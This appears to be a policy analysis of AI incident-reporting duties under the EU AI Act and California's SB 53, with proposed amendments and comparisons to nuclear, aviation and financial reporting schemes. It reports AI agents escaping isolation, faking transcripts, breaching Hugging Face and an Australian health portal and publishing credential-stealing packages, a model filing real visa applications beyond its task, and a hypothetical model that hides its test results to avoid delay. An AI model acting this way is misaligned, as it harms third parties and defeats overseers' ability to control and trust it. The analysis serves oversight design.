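In Europe, OpenAI's duty to report incidents came from Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act, which relies on the list of harms in Article 3(49). Legislators wrote that list for AI systems. They added the rules on general models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 but never adapted the list to those models.

The Institute for Law & AI considers each harm in turn. No one died or suffered damage to their health. Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, and no public evidence points to a sufficiently serious breach of fundamental rights. That leaves "serious harm to property", and in rules about AI systems "property" appears to mean physical objects. The agents copied data and took control of servers but did not break any equipment. On the wording of the Act alone, OpenAI probably did not have to report anything.

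The European Commission has tried to close this gap. Its guidelines on general models treat "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure", such as cyberattacks and the copying out of weights, as serious incidents. The Code of Practice contains similar wording. Neither document binds companies or courts, but only the Commission enforces these rules, and it has said it will apply its own reading. A developer that relies on the narrower reading therefore takes a risk.

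The Institute for Law & AI argues that a breach "related to the model" includes attacks by the model, though the phrase could mean only attacks on it, such as the theft of its weights. The Commission's examples include "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies out its own weights, so the Commission must have had in mind breaches that the model itself causes. Measure 9.3 of the Code is better evidence for this reading, because it requires a report when a model's involvement "directly or indirectly" led to a serious cybersecurity breach. The agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. This may offer a simpler argument, because it fits the phrase "the model or its physical infrastructure" more easily than the attack on Hugging Face does.

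It is also unclear when a breach becomes "serious". The Institute points to the number of agents, their escape from isolation and their faked transcripts. These are sensible signs, but a developer may not know about them when it has to decide whether a breach is serious. The Code allows five days for a first report on a cybersecurity breach, but METR and Redwood published their findings five weeks after OpenAI's announcement.

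### A model that OpenAI never meant to sell

OpenAI's internal research model carried out most of the attack, but it was not on the EU market and so might not have triggered the duty by itself.

GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement makes it much easier to argue that the incident had to be reported. OpenAI released Sol on 9 July, two days before the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. According to OpenAI, agents running on Sol reproduced one of the exploits and copied some private test data into a public dataset. The Act covers incidents to which a model leads "directly or indirectly", so the Institute for Law & AI argues that Sol's part was enough to bring the incident under the Act. It argues that the report would then have to describe the internal model too, because one that left out the main attacker would hardly contain the "relevant information" the Act requires.

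The release date may matter less than this suggests. The Institute cites authors who argue that a model intended for the EU market must comply from the start of its development, even though the rules can't be enforced until it launches. By that argument, the rules would cover Sol before 9 July, but it is less clear that they would cover a model the developer never intends to sell.

OpenAI would therefore have had a reasonable legal argument for not reporting to the EU's AI Office if it had tested only the internal model. In fact, the office received a report that California, where OpenAI is based, had no clear right to demand. The Act allows EU regulators to share such information with their American counterparts.

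### RubyGems and the Australian health portal

In May 2026, OpenAI's agents uploaded hundreds of packages to RubyGems, where programmers share code written in the Ruby language. Some of the packages tried to steal users' credentials. SB 53 probably did not cover this, because there are no reports of injuries or of damage near $1 billion, and the deception category applies only when a model deceives its own developer, not when it tricks strangers into installing a harmful package.

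The case for reporting the RubyGems incident under the European rules is similar to the one for Hugging Face, but weaker. Again there was no physical damage, so a report would have depended on the Commission's wider reading. If the packages failed to steal anything, the incident may have been only a near miss, and the Institute for Law & AI says the Commission still needs to clarify whether near misses count. Whether the rules applied could also depend on whether the agents ran on a model already for sale.

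OpenAI did not report the incident to the AI Office. The Institute suggests that legal uncertainty may be part of the reason, but there are other possible explanations. The Commission could not enforce the duty until August, so not reporting it in May carried little immediate risk, and OpenAI may not have traced the packages to its own agents until later.

The California Attorney General says that OpenAI's agents attacked foreign government databases "storing sensitive health information". SB 53 has no category for a loss of privacy, however sensitive the records, so the June breach of the Australian government's health portal would also fall outside it unless somebody was injured or the deception category applied.

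The Australian case may well fall outside the EU definition's fundamental rights category. EU law treats data protection as a fundamental right, but Article 3(49) covers only infringements of obligations under EU law, which may not protect Australian patients whose records sit in an Australian government database. The critical infrastructure category does not help much, because it requires a serious and irreversible disruption, and an intruder can read medical records without disrupting anything. A report would again have to rest on the Commission's reference to serious cybersecurity breaches. That argument is stronger here than for RubyGems, because the agents did breach the portal.

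Like OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had breakouts, which they disclosed within days of the Hugging Face announcement. None of these triggered California's law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. KQED had warned in July that a developer's silence did not prove it had had no incidents, and had named Meta as one of the silent developers.

### More than 80 incidents, 27 of them public

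California eventually learned more by using a different power. Its Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information, on 30 September. In the lawsuit that followed, Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's account of the complaint. Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026) gives the number as 28. Either count leaves more than 50 incidents undisclosed.

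It is hard to tell from these figures how dangerous the undisclosed incidents were. An agent that briefly opens a forbidden web page and an agent that steals passwords could each count as one loss of control. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. According to the complaint, the company responded to the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages addressed to outsiders. Without those details, nobody outside the company can say how many of the 80 incidents a better-drafted law should have covered.

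*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, who said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said that since July the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and fix the problem by publishing technical and independent reports, strengthening its safeguards and creating a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals. He added that OpenAI had engaged constructively with the Attorney General and would continue to do so. The quoted reply does not dispute the figure of 80.

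This defence has some merit. OpenAI published far more about the Hugging Face break-in than any law required, and companies that publish nothing attract fewer lawsuits. But if every major laboratory has the same problem, the others may have incidents that outsiders don't know about. A subpoena is a poor way to find such incidents because an authority needs a reason to start investigating. In this case, authorities had a reason because Hugging Face caught the intruders and both companies disclosed the break-in.

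### Would a wider duty have prevented the break-in?

The definitions clearly miss events that a regulator would want to know about. But reporting might not have stopped any of them, because a developer can report only what it has noticed.

On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. If California had required a report within 24 hours of discovering any cyberattack by a model, OpenAI's would have been due on 21 July, the day it announced the attack publicly. Hugging Face had already stopped the attack by then. Under California's actual 15-day limit, the report would have been due on 4 August, two weeks after the announcement.

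If the law had covered any escape from a developer's controls, OpenAI would have had to report by about mid-June the unauthorised internet use that one of its teams saw in late May. That was some four weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face. The report would have helped only if somebody acted on it, and Hugging Face might still have heard nothing. The Institute for Law & AI notes that SB 53 does not authorise the Office of Emergency Services to require a technical investigation or a follow-up report, or to pass reports to other developers exposed to the same failure.

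OpenAI had the information but did not use it well. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know about the improvised message board or understand how much the agents were communicating, and the company resumed its hacking tests a few days later. A legal duty to report every escape might have helped, because the company would have needed someone to collect the evidence from its research teams, and that person might have recognised the danger in June. This is plausible, but we can't test it using the public record.

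Some supporters of SB 1047 think the bill could have helped prevent such incidents. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that it would have let the state start setting up mandatory audits and required companies to take further measures against loss of control. Those are arguments for inspecting developers and requiring safer tests. A wider reporting duty would not by itself have required either, although it could have given an inspector a reason to visit OpenAI in June.

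## Should harm, an observable event or a judgement of risk trigger the duty?

The trigger is what starts a developer's duty to report. With a harm trigger, the duty starts once people or property have been harmed. With an event trigger, it starts when something on a fixed list happens, such as an outsider copying a model's weights, even if no harm results. With a judgement trigger, it starts when someone, usually the developer, concludes that a model has become more dangerous.

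SB 53 uses a harm trigger for three of its four categories, while the deception category combines an event with a judgement. For the gravest incidents, a short list of observable events would work better than a trigger based on harm or judgement. Such a list would still miss harms that build up slowly across many users, and if carelessly worded, it could send the authority too many trivial reports.

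### Waiting for harm

Injuries are hard to hide because victims complain, hospitals keep records and journalists ask questions. A company that fails to report one risks exposure. Few AI incidents injure anyone, so a duty triggered by injury would produce few reports, and officials could read each one properly.

A harm trigger works badly when the developer sees the dangerous event but the harm happens elsewhere. Suppose thieves copy the weights of an unreleased model that can give expert help with biological weapons, and the developer finds the copying in its logs the next day. Nobody has been injured, so SB 53 requires no report. The thieves run the model on their own computers, where the developer cannot monitor it. If they poison someone three months later, the developer may never learn that its model helped, and so may never report the theft. The police may then never learn that anyone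 stole the weights.

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, call this problem "detection asymmetry". They developed an eight-step procedure for deciding which AI incidents need an international response and applied it to ten documented incidents, asking what evidence officials would have had at different times. They argue for acting before any harm occurs when three conditions all hold: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and the harm that follows. The theft of model weights can meet all three. They chose and classified the ten incidents themselves, so their results cannot show how often a harm trigger fails.

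A harm trigger also requires showing what caused the harm. In one of the ten cases, OpenAI's internal systems flagged a user's violent conversations, the company allegedly did not alert the authorities, and the user later carried out a school shooting. Gomez and colleagues' procedure excludes this case because the AI was a possible means of detecting the danger, not a cause of it. Anyone who believes the conversations encouraged the user would classify it differently. Developers have an interest in the narrower view of causation, and they also hold the records that could settle the question.

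Their procedure therefore grades confidence in the AI's causal role rather than requiring a yes or no. Similarly, under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, a reasonable likelihood of a causal link is enough to trigger the duty to report. This helps because a developer can report before anyone has settled the cause, though the developer still makes the first estimate of that likelihood.

### Listing events in advance

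With an event trigger, nobody has to trace consequences. The developer can find a copied file or a breached control in its own records, and an authority can later check the same records to see whether the developer should have reported. SB 53's preamble, which AGORA reproduces, calls for reporting that is "mandatory, standardized, and objective". A list of events fits that description better than most of the categories legislators enacted.

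The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations require countries to report even a single case of smallpox, because waiting for an outbreak would defeat the purpose. Gomez and colleagues borrow this idea for three kinds of AI incident: a model assists with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, its weights are exfiltrated, or its developer loses control of it.

A list of reportable events can include only what its drafters thought of. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US State Department website. The model was supposed to complete a practice copy of the form, and when that failed to load, it found the real one. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the department processed none of the applications and said that nobody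 had compromised its systems. A law that listed cyberattacks and stolen weights would not cover this incident, though one that listed "loss of control" might, depending on how its drafters defined the term.

If drafters use broad wording to avoid such gaps, trivial breaches of a developer's limits carry the same legal duty as serious ones.

### Leaving it to the developer's judgement

The case for a judgement trigger is that nobody can list every danger in advance, and the developer's staff know the model best. They might recognise that an odd result in a routine test matters more than a minor injury.

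The difficulty is clearest when a model deceives its testers. Suppose a developer tests whether a new model can find security flaws. The model finds several, writes in its working notes that a high score would delay its release, and reports finding none. SB 53's exclusion for tests designed to elicit deception does not apply, so the developer must decide whether the episode shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. One researcher might argue that every earlier test result is now suspect. A colleague who wants to release the model on time might call it a quirk that appeared in one run out of thousands. Both could be sincere, and the statute offers no way to choose between them. If the colleague's view prevails, the developer will not report the episode to the state.

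Legislators could make the act itself a trigger for disclosure, such as a model giving false results to its testers. That would be an improvement, though deception is harder to observe than a copied file. Models often give wrong answers by mistake, and staff would need evidence such as the model's working notes to tell a lie from an error.

A harm trigger can also require judgement. The EU's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights. Gomez and colleagues point out that before a developer could apply this part of the definition, someone would have to identify all the relevant obligations, decide what breaches each one, and translate those decisions into signs that engineers can look for in their data. Until then, a company's lawyers have to decide case by case.

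### The Institute for Law & AI's amendments

The most detailed proposal for changing California's triggers comes from the Institute for Law & AI's *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions*, which responds to a request that Governor Newsom made in September. Its first priority is a new definition of "critical safety incident". Developers would have to report each of these events when it happens, whether or not harm results:

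- someone gains access to unreleased model weights without permission, alters them or copies them out
- a model gets round its developer's controls
- a model carries out a cyberattack autonomously
- critical infrastructure suffers damage or disruption

Harm would remain a separate ground for reporting, with a much lower threshold than today. A developer would have to report any death, serious injury or substantial property damage that a model materially contributed to, if the harm involved one of SB 53's catastrophic-risk categories or automated AI research.

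The Institute prefers observable events as triggers because they spare developers the uncertain judgement of catastrophic risk that SB 53 now requires. Even an honest company may get that judgement wrong, and the uncertainty lets a less honest one defend almost any answer. Developers have much less room to dispute an observable event, such as the discovery of their model weights on an unauthorised server.

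The Institute leaves some room for judgement. It would also require developers to report near misses and any other incident that, in their own opinion, bears materially on public safety, public health or national security. The Institute is right that this creates no legal uncertainty, because the duty depends on what the developer actually believes. That also makes the duty easy to avoid. An investigator could prove a violation if a safety manager had written that an incident threatened national security and the company reported nothing, but would struggle if the company discouraged its staff from writing such things down. The catch-all would help companies that want to report, and might have covered the visa applications, but it would put little pressure on other companies.

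The Institute's advice to Europe is less consistent with its preference for observable events. It argues that near misses should count when they indicate a material increase in the systemic risk a model poses. That is close to the wording it criticises in SB 53, and would leave European developers with the same uncertainty.

### Any model, and a duty to look

The Institute would attach the duty to the developer instead of the model. A frontier developer would then have to report incidents involving any of its foundation models (the general models on which it builds its products), including those still in training. The Institute expects more efficient training methods to produce models that fall below SB 53's compute threshold but are more capable than today's best. Attaching the duty to the developer would also avoid the doubt over whether the main model in the Hugging Face break-in was large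 enough to count.

A duty on the developer leaves out models that other people run. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download this open model, and the developer may never learn how it is used. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, cite a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models could power a worm (a program that spreads itself between computers) that changes its strategy as it spreads. They call for independent incident reporting on open models and agents. The Institute's amendments do not require this, since they bind only frontier developers.

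An event trigger also works only if the developer notices the event, so a company that doesn't look for incidents may have nothing to report. The Institute would therefore require developers to maintain "reasonable" procedures for detecting incidents. Experience in 2026 supports this requirement. According to Matias and Zhang, developers quickly identified similar incidents after the Hugging Face break-in, none of which had previously been discovered or disclosed. But the law or the authority would still have to define "reasonable", for example by specifying how much of its agents' activity a developer must record and how soon someone must review it.

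The remaining amendments concern what happens around a report:

- California's Office of Emergency Services could add new categories of incident by regulation.
- It could compel records and testimony, direct a developer to investigate specific questions, examine the systems with outside experts and publish its findings.
- Developers would have to preserve evidence of an incident for five years.
- The Office could send confidential alerts to other developers with the same vulnerability.
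- Large developers would replace their summaries of internal-use assessments with quarterly risk reports, and would have 24 hours to update the Office if a risk substantially exceeded the level they last reported.

The quarterly reports are a better place for a developer's judgement than the definition of an incident, because a developer that must describe its risks every three months cannot avoid doing so by deciding that nothing reportable has happened. The trigger for the 24-hour update still depends on judgement, however, and the word "substantially" could lead to the same disputes.

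### The industry's case for voluntary channels

In an issue brief of 12 May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face break-in, the Frontier Model Forum argued by contrast that voluntary information-sharing channels are generally better suited to near misses and weak early signals. It accepted that these can matter for safety, but said formal reports should cover events that meet specific criteria, tied to "concrete thresholds or harm categories". It also said the companies that must report should help to draft the definitions.

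The Forum is concerned that companies will share less if sharing creates legal duties. It also argues that broad definitions would produce so many reports that officials could miss the serious ones, and that vague definitions would lead each company to interpret its duty differently, so officials could not compare the reports.

The objection to vagueness supports the Institute's list at least as much as it supports the Forum's conclusion. "Someone copied unreleased weights" is more specific than most definitions of harm. The objection applies more strongly to the Institute's duty to report near misses, because the Institute does not define a near miss.

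Nobody outside the companies has the numbers needed to tell whether reports would overwhelm officials. Suppose five developers each had 80 losses of control in a year, the number California alleges OpenAI has admitted to. The state would receive 400 reports, or about eight a week, which a small office could read. Now suppose one developer's agents run a million tasks a day and get round some control in one task in 100,000. That developer alone would have to file ten reports a day, or 3,650 a year.

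Combining related incidents would reduce the number of reports. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial firms to combine technology incidents that share a root cause. If AI developers did the same, a thousand agents exploiting one flaw would produce a single report. The authority would still have to sort the reports, and Singer and colleagues say that how to sort them is one of the early choices that will shape California's system for years.

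The voluntary channel has a short record. Six companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed the Forum's agreement in March 2025. They may use what they learn from one another only for safety and security. The Forum says that sharing information has led to concrete improvements at member companies, but its brief gives no examples.

In May 2026 the Forum was still exploring how to share information with governments, and Hugging Face was not among the companies in the exchange. If OpenAI had used this channel to report the unauthorised internet access that one of its teams saw in late May, the warning would have reached its competitors but not a public authority or Hugging Face, which its agents later attacked.

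Companies sometimes volunteer embarrassing facts. Anthropic itself told the government about the visa applications and several other unintended actions, but OpenAI did not tell the EU's AI Office about RubyGems. The Forum is probably right that most anomalies should be reported voluntarily. Its argument is much less convincing for stolen weights or an agent's attack on another company, which are serious enough to require a report even when nobody gets hurt.

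### Harms that no single event reveals

Some harms have no date from which a reporting deadline could run. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Anthropic studied 1.5 million conversations with its model Claude and found that fewer than one in 1,000 had severe "disempowerment potential", roughly a risk of undermining the user's own judgement. The rate rose between late 2024 and late 2025.

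Gomez and colleagues call such harms "standing conditions". No single conversation would qualify as a serious incident, and investigators usually cannot tell whether a particular user would have fallen ill without the chatbot. If the law treats the whole pattern as an incident, the duty to report never ends and officials learn nothing new from a report. But officials never hear about the pattern if each conversation is assessed separately.

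Combining incidents with a shared cause solves part of the problem. When people used the Grok chatbot to make sexualised images of others without their consent, they produced about 6,700 an hour at the peak. Each image might count as a moderate harm, but together they were plainly severe. Psychological harm, however, may not have a recognisable peak as that episode did.

For harms without one, Gomez and colleagues propose tolerance-based monitoring, which they adapt from finance. Payment firms expect some fraud every month and escalate when losses exceed a set limit. In the same way, an AI developer would report an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of a harm, instead of each case. The authors set out three steps:

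1. Developers and authorities agree on categories of harm. At present OpenAI's "risk factors" and Anthropic's "disempowerment potential" overlap but do not match.
2. Developers measure those harms continuously, instead of publishing occasional studies.
3. Someone sets the tolerances, such as a sudden jump above the usual rate, a sustained rise over a fixed period, or a limit for a particular kind of harm.

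Suppose a chatbot has 700 million weekly users, of whom 0.07%, or 490,000, normally show signs of crisis. The authority requires a report if the rate stays above 0.09% for two weeks running. After an update, the rate rises to 0.10%, or 700,000 people, and stays there. The developer must then report, and nobody has to prove that the chatbot harmed any particular user.

One weakness of this method is that the original 490,000 people in the example never trigger a report, because their distress is part of the baseline. The rate could also rise for reasons unrelated to the model, such as a natural disaster or a change in the software that detects distress. A reliable baseline needs a lot of data, most of which developers hold, and Gomez and colleagues warn that companies will set their own baselines if nobody agrees on the categories first. Tolerances therefore suit regular statistical reporting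 better than a 72-hour emergency notice, and no AI law yet uses them.

### What California is considering

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53. According to The Next Web, the company wanted the law to cover frontier models in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. SB 53 already applies before release, so the larger changes would be the duty to monitor and a trigger that does not depend on injury.

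OpenAI proposed a narrow trigger. It would cover conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The word "could" is useful, because it would seem to include some failed attacks. But the definition requires both a threat to security controls and a threat to confidential data, and it concerns only third parties. It fits the attack on Hugging Face closely and leaves out much else, as a comparison on a plain reading of each text shows:

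| Event, with nobody injured | SB 53 today | Institute for Law & AI | OpenAI's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy an unreleased model's weights | No report | Report | No report |
| An agent gets round its controls and reaches the internet, then does nothing more | Probably no report | Report | Probably no report |
| Agents break into another company and copy its data | Probably no report | Report | Report |
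| A model cuts off a city's power, with damage below $1 billion | Probably no report | Report | No report unless it also threatens confidential data |
| A model fakes its results in a safety test | Report only if it was evading controls and the developer judges catastrophic risk materially higher | Probably report | No report |

Governor Newsom opened a wider review on 18 September with *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. The agency had to consider, among other measures, extending the definition of critical safety incidents to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that large developers had recently reported. The extension would cover the failures of 2026, but the order does not define loss of control or mention stolen weights.

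The resulting report came out on 18 November, according to KQED's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws — Before They Pass* (2026). It recommends that the state expand safety incident reporting. The governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), does not specify which events developers would have to report or what would trigger the duty. It gives more space to mandatory safety standards, independent testing and emergency shutdown powers.

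These recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts on them. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

In December Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced Assembly Bill 1, which would require companies to disclose loss-of-control incidents. Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026) reports that the bill would also lower the threshold for a catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. If the deception category stays as it is, the lower threshold would also make the judgement of risk it requires easier. A developer whose model had lied to it would have to decide whether the lie showed a materially higher risk of seriously injuring one person, and would find it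 harder to answer no.

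## How high should the bar be, and how many levels should it have?

Once legislators have chosen what kind of fact triggers a report, they must decide how serious it has to be. The bar should be very low for events that could lead to a disaster, because one early warning can justify hundreds of reports that turn out not to matter. For lesser events, the bar should depend on how much work a report takes and whether anyone has time to read it. A scheme with several severity levels can handle both, and four levels would probably be enough for AI.

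### When a report is worth its cost

Let *p* be the chance that a report about a certain kind of event reveals a real hazard that the authority did not know about. Let *V* be the value of learning about that hazard early, and *c* the cost of the report, including the developer's work in filing it and the authority's work in reading it. On average the report brings a benefit of *p* × *V*, so it is worth requiring when

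*p* × *V* > *c*, which is the same as *p* > *c* / *V*.

Suppose a report costs $200,000 and an early warning is worth $50 million. The bar is then 200,000 / 50,000,000, or 0.4%. At that rate, 250 reports cost $50 million, and one of them reveals a hazard, giving a warning worth the same amount. A legislator who wanted at least half of all reports to reveal a hazard would set the bar 125 times too high.

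The value of a warning depends on what the authority can do with it. Suppose a hazard would cause $500 million of damage, and the authority has a one in five chance of acting in time to prevent half of it. The warning is then worth $50 million, or nothing if the authority cannot act at all. Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services cannot order an investigation or alert other developers, so each report is worth less to it than to an office with those powers.

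The $200,000 in the example would pay for a thorough investigation, and a short notice costs far less. In 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) proposed rules under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which requires companies in fields such as energy and health care to report cyberattacks. CISA expected about 210,000 reports over 11 years, costing industry and government a total of about $2.6 billion. That is roughly $12,000 per report, including companies' costs for studying the rule and keeping records.

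Splitting a report into stages makes use of this difference. If a first notice costs $5,000, it is worth requiring even when the chance of a real hazard is only 0.01%. The authority can then ask for the $200,000 investigation only if, after reading the notice, it puts the chance above 0.4%.

### Crowded offices and rare disasters

The simple rule assumes that somebody reads every report. Suppose instead that an office receives 400 reports a year but can read only 100, which it picks at random. Each report then has a one in four chance of being read, so in the $50 million example, the value of filing falls to $12.5 million and the bar rises from 0.4% to 1.6%.

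Even that bar is too low, because each new report also takes attention away from the others. If the 400 reports reveal a hazard 2% of the time on average, an extra report with a 1% chance of revealing one makes the office's work worse even if it costs nothing to file. To be worth requiring, an extra report must have a chance 1.6 percentage points above the 2% average to cover its cost. This puts the bar at about 3.6%, nine times its starting level.

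The agency responsible may be understaffed. *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026) reported in September that the agency still had those vacancies while it was finishing its reporting rule. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) makes a similar point about OpenAI's proposal for mandatory federal tests of new models. Under the proposal, the government could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if the tests ran past a deadline, so the requirement would constrain them only to the extent that the testing agency had enough staff to finish on time.

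An overloaded office can hire people or sort its reports better before it raises the bar. If a one-line summary let the office pick out the 100 most worrying reports, it would avoid most of the loss in the example. Partly for this reason, CISA introduced a more detailed form in November 2026. Its questions cover whether an attack involved malware, deception, hacking techniques or an insider, and their standard vocabulary should help analysts connect attacks that look separate (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). Severity levels also sort reports, but developers assign them first and have a reason to grade their own incidents low.

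Rare disasters pull the bar the other way. Suppose most unreported hazards would each do $10 million of damage, a few would do $10 billion, and an early warning would prevent all of it. The bar for a $200,000 report then depends almost entirely on how common the disasters are:

| Share of hazards that are disasters | Average value of a warning | Bar |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $20 million | 1% |
| 1% | $110 million | 0.18% |
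| 5% | $510 million | 0.04% |

These figures are illustrative, and nobody knows the true share for AI. An authority that thinks all three are equally likely should average the values rather than use the middle one. The average is about $213 million, which gives a bar of 0.09%, half the bar from the middle estimate. Uncertainty about disasters therefore lowers the bar and is a reason to ask for more reports.

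This argument can be taken too far, since anyone can justify any report by imagining a large enough catastrophe. But a warning is worth little if the authority could not stop the catastrophe anyway, and too many reports about remote possibilities would make it harder to spot the more likely ones. The argument works best for notices that are easy to file and limited to a short list of grave events.

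### Tenfold steps in the nuclear industry

The best-known severity scale is the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES). Experts convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency developed it in 1990 to communicate how much an event matters for safety, according to the IAEA's *INES User's Manual* (2009).

The IAEA leaflet *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale* describes a scale with seven levels, plus a Level 0 for events with no safety significance. Levels 1 to 3 are called "incidents" and Levels 4 to 7 "accidents". Each level is about ten times as severe as the one below, so a major accident at Level 7 is about a million times as severe as an anomaly at Level 1. Chernobyl was a Level 7 accident and Three Mile Island a Level 5.

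National officers use INES to rate events by their effects on people and the environment, on the barriers that contain radiation, and on "defence in depth", the layers of protection meant to stop a fault from becoming an accident. An event that damages only those layers can reach Level 3 even if no radiation escapes, but it can go no higher. INES therefore puts near misses and disasters on one scale.

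Officials mainly use INES to explain events to the public and to one another. It does not set a legal reporting threshold, though the IAEA encourages member states to share information about events at Level 2 and above, and others that attract international interest.

Tenfold steps show why one kind of report cannot suit every incident. In this illustration, the value of a warning rises tenfold from row to row:

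| Value of an early warning | Bar if every report costs $200,000 | Cost of a report suited to the stakes | Bar for that report |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 40% | $1,000 | 0.2% |
| $5 million | 4% | $20,000 | 0.4% |
| $50 million | 0.4% | $200,000 | 0.4% |
| $500 million | 0.04% | $500,000 | 0.1% |

Minor events are hardly ever worth reporting when every report takes a lot of work, but an authority can feasibly collect reports on all of them if the work required grows with the seriousness of the event.

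However, AI has no equivalent of a measured dose of radiation. Officials can sort deaths and dollar losses into levels that rise tenfold, but nobody can say that one escape from a test environment was ten times as severe as another.

### Clients, hours and euros in European finance

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to report "major" technology failures. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets out what "major" means by combining several measures. A failure generally counts if it affects a critical service and passes at least two thresholds, including these:

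- more than 10% of the service's clients, or more than 100,000 clients, are affected
- the failure lasts more than 24 hours
- it affects at least two EU countries
- it costs the firm more than €100,000

Suppose a bank's payment service fails for 30 hours in one country. The failure affects 72,000 of the bank's 900,000 clients and costs it €60,000. Only the duration passes a threshold, so the bank need not report the failure unless something else about it counts. If the cost rises to €120,000, the failure becomes major and the bank must report it. A firm can run this check from its own records within hours, and two firms with the same facts should reach the same answer.

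As an exception, DORA counts a successful malicious intrusion into a critical service as major by itself if it may lead to a loss of data. An AI scheme needs a similar exception, because the theft of model weights affects no clients, interrupts no service and may cost the developer nothing at first.

The size of the thresholds also matters. California's property threshold of $1 billion is roughly ten thousand times DORA's €100,000. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a cyber breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users but kills nobody and does less than $1 billion of damage. It would not meet California's thresholds for a catastrophic risk. DORA's figures suit routine technology failures and would be too low for an emergency notice about AI, but they show that a law can include a level between minor and catastrophic incidents.

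### Accidents and incidents in American aviation

The US National Transportation Safety Board's rules divide aviation events into two classes. An accident is an event during the operation of an aircraft in which someone dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft is substantially damaged. An incident is any other event that affects or could affect safety.

Aviation rules define "serious injury" to include more than 48 hours in hospital and most broken bones, but not simple fractures of the fingers, toes or nose. A simple broken finger would therefore not make a rough landing count as an accident, although a Californian developer would have to report the same injury if a loss of control caused it.

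An airline must notify the Board immediately of any accident and of a short list of serious incidents, such as a fire in flight, a failure of the flight controls or a pilot too ill to fly. It must send a full report within ten days of an accident, but it has to send one for a listed incident only if the Board asks. Most lesser events go to voluntary channels such as the one NASA runs.

Aviation identifies accidents by the harm done and near misses by a list of events. Both have the same urgent reporting deadline, but the amount of paperwork that follows differs. That fits AI well, since the authority needs to hear about a contained theft of model weights as quickly as about a death, but may not need a long report on the theft.

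### Staged deadlines for cyberattacks

The EU's NIS2 directive covers cybersecurity in sectors such as energy, transport and health. It applies to incidents that have caused, or could cause, severe disruption or considerable damage to others, so actual harm is not necessary. Article 23 divides the report into stages:

1. Within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, the company sends an early warning. This need only state whether the company suspects a malicious act and whether other countries could be affected.
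2. Within 72 hours, it sends a first assessment of severity and impact.
3. Within a month of that assessment, it sends a final report with the likely root cause and the remedies. If the incident is still going on, it sends a progress report instead and the final one later.

The first stage takes little effort and almost no analysis, which addresses the Frontier Model Forum's objection that short deadlines leave companies no time to understand what happened.

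CIRCIA, which Congress passed in 2022, will require companies to report within 72 hours of reasonably believing that a reportable incident has occurred, and within 24 hours of paying a ransom. These duties have not begun. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule, sent the rule to the White House on 1 October 2026, and was still waiting for approval on 10 November, according to Mascellino. For now, only civilian federal agencies have to report to CISA.

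Congress wrote the deadlines into the Act but left CISA to work out which incidents count, which has proved harder. Many commenters on the agency's 2024 proposal wanted a narrower scope and less work. Wiley Rein's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* notes that the final text is not public and advises companies to keep pressing the White House on which incidents they must report. New York and Illinois have adopted the same 72-hour deadline and reasonable-belief standard for AI, but they avoided the delay by putting the definition in statute, which makes it hard to change.

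### How much goes unreported, and how much is reported needlessly

A threshold matters only if companies follow it. Reporting rates are hard to measure because unreported incidents can't be counted, but two cases provide something close to a measurement.

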